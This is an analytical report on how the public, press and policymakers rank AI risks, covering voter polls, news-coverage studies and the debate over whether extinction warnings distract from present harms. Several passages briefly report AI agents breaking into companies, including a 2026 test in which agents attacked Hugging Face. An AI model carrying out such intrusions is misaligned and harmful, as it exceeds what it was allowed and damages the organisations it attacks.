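David Shor, a pollster who works mainly for Democrats, tracks how important American voters consider 39 issues. When his firm, Blue Rose Research, surveyed 8,559 people in late January 2026, AI ranked 29th. But AI had gained more importance over the previous year than any other issue, according to the firm's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026).

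In a later post, quoted in Mowshowitz's account of the aftermath of Coxon's resignation, Shor reported that AI's salience had risen as much in one week as in the whole previous year. Baumgartner and Jones would predict such a jump. But AI was already gaining attention before Coxon resigned. Candidates in 40% of current American races had listed AI and data centres as issues on their websites by then, according to *Washington Post* figures that Gizmodo reported.

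After the jump, AI still ranked only 22nd among issues that mattered to voters, roughly level with crime and seven places higher than in January. Ranks can mislead because they don't show how far apart the issues are. If several issues in the middle of the list have almost the same score, a small gain can lift one of them past all the others.

The series also tracks AI as a single issue, so it can't show which AI risk gained importance. Shor found that 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, while 64% thought it could threaten humanity's survival. Coxon's warning was about extinction, but some of the people who now rate AI as more important may be thinking about their jobs.

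Narayanan and Kapoor cite a much lower figure from Gallup's polls, in which only about half a percent of Americans name AI or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. Both results can be true because Gallup counts only the problem people put first, and an issue can rank in the middle of most voters' lists while hardly anyone puts it at the top.

Later polls do not show whether attention has started to fall. On 2 November, EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026) reported a survey that placed the economy and living costs well ahead of AI. Both were also ahead of AI in September, so the survey does not show a decline. A fair test would repeat Shor's question with the same 39 issues.

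Eight weeks may be too soon to look for a decline. Downs did not say how long each stage should last. In an essay, the environmental scientist Donella Meadows wrote that she had watched public attention to the environment go through the full cycle twice, and that the wave after the first Earth Day in 1970 lasted almost a decade. The lack of a timescale is a weakness in Downs's account, because if interest is still high after a year, his supporters can always reply that the decline hasn't begun yet.

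### Why a risk can lose priority without shrinking

A risk can lose priority in at least four ways even when the danger stays the same or grows.

A risk may fall from the agenda because people get bored of it. The political scientist Danny Hayes, quoted in Washington Monthly on American mass shootings, describes how a dramatic event sets off a surge of coverage, which then declines unless new events keep journalists interested. In the summer of 2026, there was one AI incident after another. But if AI agents break into companies every month, break-ins stop being news, even though more of them mean more danger.

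A risk may fall from the agenda when people see what they would have to give up to reduce it. Nearly 8 in 10 Americans favoured slowing or stopping AI development in a national poll that Mowshowitz cites, but a slowdown is easy to support before anyone has said what it would involve. It could mean waiting longer for new medicines, or lower share prices for people whose pensions depend on technology companies. Downs's third stage would begin when voters start to think about such losses, and some might then prefer not to think about the risk.

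Another problem may displace a risk from the agenda. Pew Research Center's *Cost Concerns Dominate as Public's Economic Ratings Turn More Negative* (2026) found that the share of Americans very concerned about petrol and energy prices rose from 43% in January 2026, before the military conflict with Iran, to 74% in early October. In the same October survey, half were very concerned about AI's role in the economy. Those people could put petrol first when they vote without becoming any less worried about AI. The economy is especially hard to compete with for attention because, as *Issue-attention cycle* points out, it remains a perennial concern in Gallup's surveys while most other issues come and go.

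Finally, a risk may fall from the agenda because people believe that someone has dealt with it. A government that has founded an institute or held a summit can point to it when critics ask what it is doing, whether or not that has made anyone safer. An explanation of what went wrong can have the same effect. Breakthrough Journal notes that alarming reports about AI agents in 2026 were quickly followed by "debunkings" that blamed poor programming or weak security. The journal itself points out that OpenAI had deliberately switched off standard safeguards for the test in which its agents attacked Hugging Face. Officials reassured by such explanations may ask for better-secured tests and turn to other business, even if the next generation of agents is harder to contain.

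## How the press covers AI risks and how the public ranks them

In Chapel Hill in 1968, McCombs and Shaw found that the issues voters considered key closely matched those emphasized in the news. If the same is true of AI risks, the public should rank highest the ones that newspapers cover most. Two studies counted the AI risks in press coverage up to 2023 and 2024, and several American polls asked about AI in the autumn of 2026. The polls seem to contradict each other, because the share of Americans who rate AI as important is about half a percent, about a quarter or about 80%, depending on the question.

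### Opinion pages in Sweden

*Setting the AI Agenda* (Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues, 2024) examined how the Swedish debate about AI changed after the release of ChatGPT. The researchers searched a newspaper archive for opinion pieces published between January 2000 and October 2023 that mentioned AI, and found 318. Most mentioned it only in passing, so the researchers kept the 74 that were about AI.

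They then sorted the pieces by the main risk each one argued about. A short-term risk was a concrete, present-day problem, such as police using facial recognition that works badly because of racial bias in its training data. A long-term risk was a hypothetical scenario or a threat to humanity's existence. One piece about long-term risks accused leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette.

Short-term risks were the subject of 31 pieces (42%) and long-term risks the subject of 11 (15%). The other 32 didn't argue about risk. From January 2023 newspapers published many more pieces about AI, and those about short-term risks increased the most. The open letter calling for a pause and the statement on extinction both came out that year, so loss of control could be the main topic of the international debate while remaining a minority subject on one country's opinion pages.

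Academics wrote eight of the 11 long-term pieces, and politicians, campaign groups and computer scientists wrote none. A single mathematician wrote four. In a sample this small, one persistent author can noticeably change how much attention a risk seems to get.

Opinion pieces show what contributors want to argue and what editors will accept, which may differ from what reporters cover. The three coders also divided the pieces among themselves, so most pieces probably had only one coder. One of the researchers had co-written two of the 74 pieces, including one whose title claims that scaremongering about AI hides the real problems, but a colleague coded both.

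Earlier research summarised by Bruinsma and colleagues also found that news coverage focused mostly on present-day risks. In a mainly American sample that ended in 2021, 47% of articles centred on AI explicitly discussed risks, which fell into four types: cybercrime, false information, surveillance and biased data. A Canadian study found that the mainstream press was reluctant to cover controversies about AI because Canada treated its AI industry as a national project.

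### News in six countries

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) measured news coverage on a much larger scale. The researchers used 40 AI-related keywords to find and download 31,252 English-language articles published by outlets in six countries between January 2022 and October 2024. OpenAI's model GPT-4o identified 36,793 harms in 12,385 of these articles and sorted them into the seven domains of the AI Risk Repository. On 300 harms that the researchers had also sorted by hand, the model scored 0.90 on a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect.

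The table covers four of the seven domains and gives the share of each country's articles that mentioned each one. The shares can add up to more than 100% because one article can mention several domains.

| Country | Economic, social and environmental harm | Misuse | Discrimination and toxic content | Misinformation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 37.3% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 19.5% |
| United Kingdom | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.4% |
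| Australia | 34.5% | 38.6% | 20.5% | 21.9% |
| India | 28.9% | 34.5% | 15.5% | 16.4% |
| Israel | 25.1% | 34.9% | 25.9% | 15.4% |
| South Africa | 44.6% | 32.5% | 24.2% | 18.9% |

Misuse came first in four of the six countries, but economic, social and environmental harm came first in the combined sample because almost two thirds of the articles were American.

Failures and limitations of AI systems got less coverage. Their share of articles was highest in Israel (21.4%) and the United States (20.0%). This domain also includes systems that simply work badly, so loss of control must have appeared in fewer articles than these figures suggest. Overreliance on AI and loss of human agency came last, with 9.3% of articles.

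The first column also combines jobs with inequality, cultural change and environmental damage, so it can't show how many articles were about jobs. It counts an article about a data centre's water use in the same way as one about redundancies.

Journalists' priorities differed somewhat from those of the experts whose frameworks make up the repository. Misinformation appeared in 46% of those frameworks, the lowest share of the seven domains. It ranked higher in the news, probably because reporters often cover false information in their election stories.

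The sample leaves out a lot of journalism. After removing sites that only republish other material, Allaham and colleagues had 178,172 web addresses but could download only 17.5% of them. Many of the rest had disappeared or were behind paywalls. The researchers also left out news in other languages, which matters most for India and South Africa. And the sample ends almost two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so it can't show how the press covered AI risks in 2026.

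### Left and right in the American press

Allaham and colleagues also compared 69 American outlets by political leaning, using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check. Right-wing outlets mentioned misuse most often, in 43.1% of articles, while 25.7% mentioned economic, social and environmental harm. Left-wing outlets mentioned economic, social and environmental harm most often, in 36.7% of articles.

Left-wing outlets covered misuse almost as often as right-wing outlets did. It appeared in 36.2% of left-wing articles, half a percentage point less, which is a gap of about five articles out of nearly a thousand. Centre-right outlets, not left-wing ones, had the most coverage of economic, social and environmental harm, at 40.2%. The main difference was therefore between right-wing outlets and all the others, and right-wing outlets published only about 460 of the 7,893 American articles.

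Right-wing and left-wing outlets also sometimes meant opposite things by the same risk. When they covered misuse, right-wing outlets wrote about governments misusing AI to "make AI woke" or to remove conservative ideas from the internet, while left-wing outlets wrote about AI being used to spread far-right conspiracy theories. Very few of their articles described AI advising terrorists on biological weapons, the kind of misuse that most concerns many safety researchers. A large share of coverage for misuse therefore doesn't mean the press paid much attention to such weapons.

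Coverage of discrimination was similarly split, appearing in 36.1% of articles in right-wing outlets and 24.9% of those in left-wing ones. Right-wing outlets complained that Google's Gemini had depicted America's founding fathers as people of colour, and that chatbots were biased against conservatives. Left-wing outlets reported on mortgage software that rejected applicants of colour, and on a woman who was eight months pregnant when police wrongly arrested her after a facial recognition error.

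When covering failures of AI systems, left-wing outlets tended to describe chatbots with weak safeguards, while right-wing outlets described human extinction and loss of control. Allaham and colleagues give examples of these differences but no counts, so it's unclear how common each kind of coverage was.

### Why the questions give different answers

In October 2026, the Associated Press-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research asked Americans what their government should prioritise on AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. Yet when Gallup asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, about half a percent name AI or advancing technology.

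The AP-NORC poll measures concern, and its respondents can call human control, jobs, the environment and economic growth all very important. The Gallup poll measures salience. Its respondents answer in their own words, so they name AI only if they think of it without a reminder and consider it more important than every other problem.

An invented example shows how much the format matters. Three voters privately score three issues from 0 to 10 by how strongly each one affects their vote.

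| Voter | Cost of living | Democracy | AI | Most important issue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10 | 6 | 8 | Cost of living |
| Ben | 8 | 10 | 7 | Democracy |
| Carla | 9 | 5 | 7 | Cost of living |

Suppose a pollster asks the three voters whether each issue is a major factor, and they say yes to any issue they score 7 or higher. All three will call AI a major factor, but only Ben will call democracy one. If the pollster instead asks each voter to pick one issue, democracy gets one vote and AI gets none. AI ranks ahead of democracy in the first poll and behind it in the second, even though the voters hold the same opinions in both.

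The formats also respond differently to changes in public concern. If all three voters raised their score for AI by one point, the pick-one result would still be zero. Concern about AI can grow for years without appearing in a pick-one poll, then show up suddenly once it overtakes other issues. In a rate-each poll, the figure for AI can rise because people have become more worried about everything, even though AI's place among their priorities hasn't changed.

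### The midterm elections of November 2026

After the midterms, one pollster reported that AI had driven almost nobody's vote, while exit polls suggested that it had mattered to most voters. Brent Buchanan, the founder of the Republican polling firm Cygnal, told a webinar on 10 November that AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent of what drove their vote" (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). "Option" suggests that respondents chose from a list, but Mills doesn't give the wording of the question.

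An NBC exit poll produced much higher numbers. Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers* reports that 23% of voters said data centres were "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, 56% in total. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) also reported that AI data centres were a major factor for over half of voters, though not the most crucial issue.

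The two networks may be reporting the same survey. In 2025, according to CBS News, the research company SSRS conducted one poll for ABC, the Associated Press, CBS, CNN, Fox News and NBC. If that arrangement continued in 2026, agreement between the two networks isn't independent confirmation.

The AP Voter Poll, a survey of roughly 100,000 midterm voters, shows how much a question's format can change the result, even for the top issue. When voters rated factors separately, about 9 in 10 called the cost of living crucial or major, according to Boston 25 News' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies* (2026). But PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that only about 4 in 10 named the economy as the most important issue facing the country, while about 3 in 10 chose the state of democracy.

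That left about 3 in 10 voters for all other issues combined, including health care, immigration and AI. Yet about a quarter of voters in the same survey called AI a crucial factor.

Cygnal's 1% is compatible with these figures. If 23 of every 100 voters consider AI crucial, only one of them has to rank it above every other issue to produce Cygnal's result. The other 22 could put the cost of living first, which is plausible because majorities of women, young voters and Latinos called it crucial (CBS News, 2026).

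Some polls let people pick several issues. In April 2026, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to voters in November. AI or data centres were included by 6%, and inflation and the cost of living by 93%. The poll measured what staff expected rather than what voters thought, but those expectations can influence how much time Congress gives an issue.

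| Type of question | Source | Who answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name the top problem | Gallup | US adults | About 0.5% named AI or technology |
| Pick what drove your vote | Cygnal, in Mills | Voters | 1% chose AI |
| Pick voters' top three issues | Punchbowl News | Senior congressional staff | 6% included AI or data centres |
| Rate each factor in your vote | AP Voter Poll, in Boston 25 News | Voters | About 25% called AI crucial |
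| Rate each factor in your vote | NBC exit poll, in Nazzaro and Frazin | Voters | 56% called data centres crucial or major |
| Rate each aim for government | AP-NORC, in the Los Angeles Times | US adults | About 80% called human control highly important |

Neither 1% nor 56% is a good estimate of how many votes AI changed. A voter whose main issue was the cost of living may still have rejected a candidate over a data centre, and a voter who called data centres a major factor might have voted the same way anyway.

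*Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) uses an August 2026 survey of 1,000 American adults to test whether opinions about data centres predict how people vote. Among opponents of local data centres, 48% planned to support the Democratic candidate for the House of Representatives and 25% the Republican. Opponents remained more likely to favour Democrats after the researchers controlled for party, ideology and demographics.

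This suggests, but doesn't prove, that data centres influenced some votes. People often adopt the positions of candidates they already like, and many Democrats campaigned against data centres. The survey also took place more than two months before the election, so it recorded only what people intended to do.

### Which AI risks people have in mind

People may vote against a data centre for reasons unrelated to AI. When Talking Points Memo's researchers asked people to explain their opposition in their own words, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% higher utility bills. Only 13% expressed a broad distrust of AI or its industry. Most of these reasons are everyday harms, and several would apply equally to a noisy factory that used a lot of water.

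Some observers think data centres symbolise wider fears. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, told Nazzaro and Frazin that data centres represent people's anxiety about losing their jobs to AI as well as the rising price of energy. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, made a similar argument at the webinar Mills describes, but warned against dismissing the complaints about water and electricity as irrational.

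People's answers in the survey give little reason to count opposition to data centres as concern about loss of control. The survey doesn't rule out that connection, because people may find it easier to explain a concern about water than a vague fear of AI.

Opposition to data centres seems to have risen quickly. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) cites a September 2025 poll in which Americans were evenly split, with 44% in support. By August 2026, 65% opposed having one in their community, as did 76% of voters in the NBC exit poll. These polls used different samples and probably different questions, so the exact size of the change is uncertain. In local ballot measures, where voters could decide the issue without weighing it against prices or democracy, the side opposing development won 40 of 41 contests.

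Fear of losing work to technology has also grown. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told Gallup they worried that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year. When David Shor's polling asked voters about the country rather than their own jobs, 80% thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years. Many people evidently expect AI to replace workers but don't expect to lose their own jobs to it.

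People who fear for their own jobs have a stronger reason to put AI first when they vote than people who expect strangers to lose theirs. If layoffs spread, the 27% figure might be a better guide for politicians than the 80% figure to how much AI will matter to voters.

### The public's order and the press's order

The public's priorities only partly match the earlier news coverage. Economic, social and environmental harm was the most covered domain in American news between 2022 and 2024, and protecting workers ranked near the top of the AP-NORC results. Human control of AI ranked just as high, although AI system failures of any kind had appeared in only a fifth of American articles.

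One explanation is that news coverage changed. AI led the American evening newscasts in mid-September 2026, after Jacob Coxon's resignation and a few weeks before the AP-NORC poll. Another is that people don't need much coverage to want humans to stay in control of machines. A truck driver in Minnesota told AP reporters that his main worry was losing his job to self-driving trucks, then brought up the 1984 film *Terminator*.

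In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 people rated control highly and about as many rated jobs highly, so the poll doesn't show which the public cares about more. Both ranked above promoting innovation, which about half of Americans rated highly, and competing with China, which slightly fewer did. In Shor's polling, by contrast, clearly more voters expected widespread job losses than thought AI could threaten humanity's survival. People may consider extinction less likely than unemployment but equally important to prevent because it would be so much worse.

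Misuse is the hardest risk to compare between press coverage and public rankings. It was the first or second most commonly covered domain in every country that Allaham and colleagues studied, but it isn't among the public priorities that the Los Angeles Times reports. The pollsters may not have asked about misuse, so its absence doesn't show that the public ranks it low.

Party differences in the poll were also smaller than the differences between newspapers might suggest. Most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on human control and protecting workers. They disagreed more about the environment, which Democrats rated higher, and about the speed of AI development. About three quarters of Democrats thought AI was developing too fast, compared with half of Republicans.

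Whether coverage changes the public's priorities may depend on how much of it there is. A Swedish study that Bruinsma and colleagues cite found that people came to see issues as more important after traditional news media covered them more, but it found no such effect for issues low on the media's agenda. If AI risks work the same way, a few articles about a neglected risk, such as people relying too much on chatbots, would probably do little to make the public rank it higher.

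## Whether attention to one AI risk takes it from another

Most Americans in the AP-NORC poll wanted their government both to keep AI under human control and to protect workers, so people can evidently worry about both. But since 2023, some of the best-known researchers on bias and labour have argued that warnings of existential risk (danger to humanity's survival) distract from the harms AI already does. Others think that concern about one AI risk makes people take the others more seriously.

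### The case for distraction

The dispute became public in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published its letter calling for a pause in AI training. The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of language models. Three days later Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected in a statement from Gebru's research institute, DAIR (2023).

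They supported some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarks on AI-generated media, but complained that it addressed none of the harms already happening: exploited workers, stolen data, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They wrote that it was dangerous to be distracted by a "fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted laws to make companies disclose their training data and answer for what their products do. Mitchell was blunter in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*: "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

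That June, an editorial in *Nature* took the same side. According to the extract in AI Now Institute's *Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, talk of an all-powerful machine encourages countries to race to build it, which attracts investment and weakens the case for regulating the industry. It also lets executives and technologists dominate the debate and excludes others.

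Together these complaints form a theory of how distraction happens. *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, an essay by Lajoie, Sridhar, Blake Richards and Blaise Agüera y Arcas, starts from the fact that people and institutions have finite attention. Suppose a minister hears a briefing on ten AI risks. She will forget most of them, but Richards is sure that politicians will remember extinction, so it gets the attention she could have given to biased mortgage software. She asks for advice from people who understand the most powerful AI, many of whom work for the companies building it, and they propose rules for future models. The companies look responsible, and the mortgage software goes on rejecting applicants.

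In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) challenged the theory that talk of extinction distracts from AI's present risks. They asked whether each supposed effect exists, whether talk of extinction causes it, and whether it would distract anyone. Investment in generative AI had grown nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they thought ChatGPT was a simpler explanation than warnings of extinction. They added that more investment could pay for work on both present and future risks, and that academics and civil society groups had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as well as executives with products to sell.

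One of these critics, Risto Uuk, works for the Future of Life Institute, which wrote the pause letter. The critics also slightly overstated their case when they said there was no evidence that talk of existential risk increases investment. In one major case, Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* helped motivate the founding of OpenAI, according to Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies*.

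### The case that AI worries help each other

Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks* that fixing AI's current problems could also help to prevent extinction. If a chatbot encourages a teenager to harm himself, a legislature might respond by requiring safety tests before release and independent audits, and by making developers legally liable. Inspectors with the power to test and audit models can also check whether a model can break into other companies' computers.

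Lajoie and Sridhar, who think the risk of extinction is illusory, agree that work on present harms would also help against long-term ones. This argument gives people worried about extinction a reason to support rules on bias or chatbots, but it doesn't show that warnings about extinction help a rejected mortgage applicant. To help the applicant, those warnings would have to raise interest in AI's harms generally.

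Some people on the safety side have the opposite complaint, that attention to everyday harms distracts from the risk of extinction. In *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about extinction for more than a decade, asks for one name for preventing AI from killing everyone and another for making bank loans fair. Others in the industry worried that conservatives would see all safety work as "woke AI" if it included diversity and content moderation.

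*Nature and the machines* criticises *Nature*'s editorial on different grounds, calling it "a serious failure of judgement" because the journal didn't consider the consequences of being wrong. If extinction is a real possibility, ignoring it could do far more harm than giving it too much attention. That may be a good reason to worry about extinction, but it doesn't settle whether the worry takes attention from anything else, since even a justified worry can.

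### Three experiments on public concern

Warnings that AI could cause extinction might distract from present harms in at least three ways. They might make the public less worried about those harms, draw money away from work on them, or take up ministers' and legislators' time. Any of these could happen without the others. Research on the "finite pool of worry" gives some reason to doubt the first, since the pandemic reduced attention to climate change without much reducing concern about it.

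*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested the claim about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi recruited 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June, for a total of 10,800 people, none of whom took part twice.

The study had four groups of participants. The first read five news headlines with short opening texts about AI as a threat to humanity, the second read five about its immediate harms, the third read five about its benefits, and the fourth read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in writing style would not affect the results.

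Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits in up to three ways. "Capability" was whether AI would or could cause an outcome, "likelihood" was the chance of it happening within ten years, and "impact" was how significant it would be if it happened. The first experiment used only the capability question. Hoes and Gilardi then realised that people might confuse how likely an outcome was with how bad it would be, so they asked about these separately in the second experiment. The third used all three questions.

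The table gives the effect of reading the existential headlines. The adjusted P-value measures how easily chance alone could produce a difference that large, after correcting for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually call a result significant if this value is below 0.05.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
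| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the last seven changes in the table should be negative. Six are positive, though only one of those is significant.

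The exception came from the second experiment, where people who read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower. This was the largest change in the table, and it narrowly missed statistical significance. The third experiment found no such drop. Its result is probably more reliable, because the experiment was larger and each participant rated every statement instead of one chosen at random. But it included no Britons, so it couldn't rule out an effect that exists only in Britain.

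Participants thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them, whichever headlines they had read. They rated the impact of the two about equally, which is odd if they took the existential statements literally. Perhaps a ten-point scale is too narrow to show how much worse extinction would be than a biased hiring tool.

These experiments are strong evidence against a simple kind of distraction, in which people who read about extinction stop worrying about bias. They can't show much about salience, because the results come from separate ratings of each risk. The first two experiments also included ranking questions, but Hoes and Gilardi based their test of distraction on the ratings. Someone could rate both risks 8 out of 10 and still vote, donate or write to her representative about only one. Reading five headlines in one sitting is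 also very different from months of news coverage in which extinction takes space from other stories.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, similarly treats the experiments as evidence that one AI risk does not distract individuals from another, but leaves open the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Hoes is also cautious. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, she says only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

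### Looking for displacement in 2023

In late 2023 an AI governance researcher, who acknowledged leaning towards the existential-risk side, examined real events for evidence that concern about extinction distracts from AI's present harms. Interest in extinction risk from AI had jumped that spring. If it was drawing attention away from present harms, searches, followers, grants or policies concerned with those harms should have suffered.

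Interest in existential risk mostly didn't draw Google searches away from other topics. One researcher used search data from January 2022 onwards to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 other topics, organisations and people, after allowing for interest in AI generally. For ten of the 14, the effect could have been zero. Searches for Emily Bender and for the Algorithmic Justice League, a group that campaigns against biased AI, rose with interest in existential risk, while searches for "AI ethics" and copyright fell.

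Copyright had the clearest estimated loss of search interest, about 0.3 standard deviations for each standard deviation of extra interest in existential risk. Searches for copyright were still higher after the spring than before it, so if the estimate is right, talk of extinction slowed the growth of interest in copyright without reversing it. The estimate assumes that no hidden cause affected both kinds of search, but a single lawsuit over training data could easily have affected both.

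Critics of AI's present harms also kept gaining followers on Twitter, some faster than before. This may have been partly because journalists wanted someone to argue against the extinction warnings.

Grants rose as well. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years in 2021, then $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, which is almost four times as much per year. Gebru's institute got $1 million over three years in 2021 and $1.1 million over two years in 2023. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on AI's present harms. But foundations often take months to approve a grant, so they may have decided on some of this money before the spring. The foundations that fund bias research were also not the ones most interested in extinction, so their grants are poor evidence of whether money moved from one risk to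 the other.

The evidence on how officials divided their time was the most mixed. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as dangerous models, and Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, privacy and workers' rights. But at the British summit that November, three of the four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness.

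The summit's organisers had explained that existing international processes and national governments could handle present harms better. That division of work is reasonable if those processes and governments do address present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that a House of Lords committee in Britain also warned policymakers against being distracted by apocalyptic concerns. The committee's list of near-term risks was headed by cyberattacks, child abuse material and terrorist content rather than bias or jobs, so even people who agree that extinction is a distraction may disagree about which harms it draws attention away from.

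### Which warnings make people want to act

Hoes and Gilardi's rating questions let people call every risk serious, but a later survey made people choose between messages about different risks. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to sign a petition or contact their representative. They wrote 18 messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Fifteen times, each person saw four random messages and picked the most and least compelling.

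Messages about jobs did best on average, followed by messages about children. Messages about existential risk came last on average and ranked last or second-last in most groups, though they ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24. Messages about weapons did moderately well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents.

Some of these rankings depend on how well the researchers wrote the messages. Mental health scored badly largely because of one line about an AI therapist that made its user doubt what was real. Without that line, the theme would have been about average. The researchers work for advocacy and campaigning organisations and had argued for concrete messages before presenting the test. Nobody in the survey had to sign or send anything, so the results show what people thought would move them.

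The format is more like a pick-one poll than like Hoes and Gilardi's ratings. A theme can score well only if others score badly, so the test can rank messages but can't show that hearing about extinction makes anyone less willing to act on jobs. Extinction did lose when Americans had to choose, which weakens one assumption of the distraction theory, that extinction will beat every other risk whenever they compete.

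Eleven months later, Jacob Coxon's warning of extinction spread across X and the evening news. The two results are compatible, because a warning can hold people's attention without making them want to write to Congress. Coxon's post also carried the news that he was giving up his job, and a message test can't reproduce that kind of news.

Trippenbach and colleagues also found a hint that attention to one AI risk can increase attention to others. Worldwide Google searches for "AI extinction" were highest in late May 2023, when the statement on extinction came out. They had a smaller peak in August 2025, when searches for "AI suicide" surged much more after news coverage of the death of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian. Searches for "AI regulation", which had been close to zero, rose too. The coverage of Raine's death may have led some people to look up other dangers of AI, although search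 counts can't show whether the same people made all three searches.

### The objection after Coxon

When Hoes and Gilardi's paper came out in 2025, Arvind Narayanan wrote that he had been wrong about the distraction argument and had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He didn't think the argument had held up for public policy either. Since Biden's order, he said, the ethics and safety camps had often benefited from each other's work, even though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

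By October 2026 Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor had a new objection to warnings of extinction, set out in AI as Normal Technology. They accept that the warnings are sincere but consider them wrong and counterproductive. The risks they see as neglected now include catastrophes, such as pandemics or a cyberattack that takes down much of the internet. They think governments spend far too little on preparing for these, although a 2019 estimate put the cost of preparing for pandemics at only $1 to $2 per person per year in most countries. They also worry about slow damage, such as chatbots taking readers away from news sites. In their view, the media favour existential risk over these better-grounded dangers.

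Others made similar complaints that autumn. Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* quotes Bender's objection that news coverage treated people inside the industry as experts and put its critics in a "sceptics box". Much the same complaint had appeared in *Nature* in 2023. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that arguments about doom and corporate motives had "overshadowed" careful study of the risks.

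Narayanan and Kapoor's best evidence is that the AI agents' attack on Hugging Face got much less coverage than Coxon did. This shows that the press preferred the Coxon story, but not that it displaced coverage of the attack. Most of the news about the attack came out in July and August, before Coxon resigned, so his resignation can't explain why so few people noticed the attack at the time.

Coxon's resignation may even have brought the attack on Hugging Face back into the news. Texas Public Radio's *The AI safety debate is confusing* (2026), a guide for listeners published 18 days after his post, describes his warning and then the swarm of agents that carried out the attack. The attack gave reporters a recent example to use when explaining why someone might fear AI.

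Their argument about policy is harder to dismiss. A legislature frightened of extinction might pass rules for a handful of the most advanced models and do nothing about hospitals with outdated security. But it might also pay for better cyberdefences, which would help against both criminals and rogue agents. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* suggests that the two sides could coexist, because visible short-term safety benefits could make investment in long-term risks seem more legitimate. It adds that a focus on extinction becomes harmful when it crowds out other research.

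### Which version holds up

The claim that extinction warnings reduce public concern about present harms has the least support. Three experiments looked for this effect, and the one result that resembled it did not appear again. The claim that the warnings draw money away from work on present harms also has little support so far, since the best-known critics' organisations received larger grants in the year the warnings became prominent. But nobody knows how much they would have received without the warnings.

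The claim that existential risk takes officials' time away from present harms has the most support, though the evidence is still thin. Ministers and committees have limited time, and three of the four roundtables on risk at the 2023 AI Safety Summit dealt with subjects related to existential risk. However, nobody has measured whether officials spent less time on present harms as a result.

Parliamentary records could help to answer this. Researchers could count the hours that committees spent on each AI risk in the year before and the year after Coxon's resignation, then check whether the hours on bias, jobs or privacy fell. They would also need to count hearings on other subjects, because a new session on extinction might replace one on farming. Comparing countries where his warning was big news with countries where it wasn't would help to separate its effect from that of elections and recesses.

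## How experts rank AI risks

A committee with only a few hours for AI needs a way to decide which risks to consider. One option is to ask experts how much harm each risk is likely to cause.

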